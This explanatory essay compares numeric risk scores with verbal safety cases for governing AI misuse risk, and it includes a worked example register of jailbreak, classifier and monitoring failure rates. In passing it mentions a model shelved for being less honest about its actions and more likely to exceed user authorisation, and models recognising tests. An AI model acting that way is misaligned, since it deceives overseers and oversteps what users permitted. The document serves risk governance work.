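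Numbers are useful because people can check them against a limit, add them up and find out where they disagree. Anthropic's "low" rating for novel weapons covered estimates that differed by a factor of 400, so a reader given only the word could not tell whether a new safeguard had made any difference. In the invented example, a critic who thinks the monitoring misses 90% of attacks, not 60%, can calculate that this would raise the yearly risk from 0.16% to 0.19%, so the disagreement hardly matters.

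Critics of numerical scores reply that a figure such as 0.002% looks like a measurement even if someone made it up. Space Shuttle managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure per flight was precise, but it was less informative than admitting ignorance would have been. A company might also measure whatever gives it a good figure, such as resistance to old jailbreaks, and neglect weaknesses that are hard to count.

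Some developers therefore state their standard in words and argue that they meet it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A structured argument can include evidence that is hard to express as a number, such as signs in a transcript that a model suspected it was being tested. Reviewers can also challenge a particular step in the argument. The definition of a safety case given by Feakins and colleagues does not require a probability.

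A standard stated in words can stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. However, outsiders do not know how much better the model would have had to be. The meaning of "sufficiently" can also change between releases without anyone rewriting the policy, and commercial pressure makes it more likely to loosen than to tighten.

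The two approaches are compatible, because a safety case can give a range for each step of its argument. A range from 0.01% to 1% is imprecise, but it is more informative than "low". If the assessors can't agree even on a range, they should record that, because decision-makers especially need to know it.

Other critics reject both approaches, at least for the most powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, holds that present frameworks imply unjustified confidence, because listing conditions for continuing suggests that somebody knows which conditions would be enough.

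Part of this view has official support. AISI wrote to the prime minister that there is no reliable evidence that existing methods are sufficient to oversee and control substantially more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. Altman and Brockman also argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

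Suppose a much more powerful system has a 50% chance per year of causing a catastrophe without controls. To meet a tolerance of 0.01% per year, its controls could let through at most one attempt in 5,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 15,000 representative trials without a failure, and even those would be weak evidence if the system recognised them as tests.

Defenders of frameworks can answer that a good one should lead to the same conclusion. If nobody has evidence that a control works on a new kind of system, the assessor should give the control no credit, so the residual score equals the score without controls. Under a strict rule, the company would then have to stop. Companies and governments still have to make decisions about present models, and a framework at least records what they relied on.

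This answer is sound only if companies follow the rule even when doing so is expensive. It also does not help if assessors underestimate the danger before controls, because a low enough estimate will meet any tolerance without controls. MIRI's objection is therefore stronger against frameworks that let a company choose its own limit and judge its own evidence than against one that lets an outside body order the company to stop. It is also much stronger for future systems than for a filter on a current model, because testers can measure how well the filter works.

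### What a register entry should include

Campos and colleagues suggest that a risk register should list each risk's owner, its level before and after controls, the indicators of danger and control, how those indicators match up, and a plan of action. Their list has no separate field for the date of the last test or for the share of use that the controls cover. Both fields would have been useful in 2026. To fill in the coverage field, someone at Anthropic would have had to ask whether the filters ran on the contractor platforms.

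For the invented company, a fuller entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chance without controls | 2% a year; experts' range 0.5% to 5% |
| Chance with controls credited by evidence | 0.16% a year; range 0.015% to 0.73% |
| Score before and after controls | 15 before; 10 after, with a range of 5 to 15 |
| Refusal training | Misses up to 50%; outside experts attacked it on 12 October |
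| Blocking classifier | Misses up to 10%; outside experts attacked it on 12 October |
| Account monitoring | Misses up to 60%; staff staged attacks on 20 October |
| Coverage | At least 95%; random sample of conversations on 2 November, with daily test messages in every product |
| Shared failures | Not tested |
| Events that require a new score | A new model, a change to any control, a new way to reach the model, a successful universal jailbreak, or a near miss |

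The low end of the range for the residual risk combines the lowest expert estimate with the failure rates that testers observed. The high end combines the highest expert estimate with the upper limits on the controls' failure rates and assumes that the controls share as many failures as possible. The two ends differ by a factor of almost 50. The high end scores 15, the same as the risk without controls, because both risks fall in the same band. A government that required a safety margin could make the company use this higher score until it had tested for shared failures.

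The kind of test matters as much as its date. If the register recorded only "tested in October", a reader might assume the company had checked both how well the classifier works and how often it is on.

The last row needs a consequence, or staff could note an event and leave the old score in place. One option is to withdraw a control's credit until someone retests it. If the company updates its classifier and the credit lapses, the fraction getting through rises to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.335. The yearly risk becomes 0.67% and the score returns to 15. Where senior leaders must approve high residual scores, they would have to review the risk again after the update.

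Withdrawing all the credit is harsh, since a classifier that worked last week probably still works after a minor update. A company could instead keep part of the credit for a short period if an automatic test shows that the classifier is running. The rule should be stricter for a new model, because old results are weak evidence of how well a control will hold against greater capabilities.

Some of these events happen outside the company. Campos and colleagues recommend tracking changes such as criminals using language models more, or new tools that make an existing model more capable. These could raise the 2% even if every control kept working as it did in the last test.
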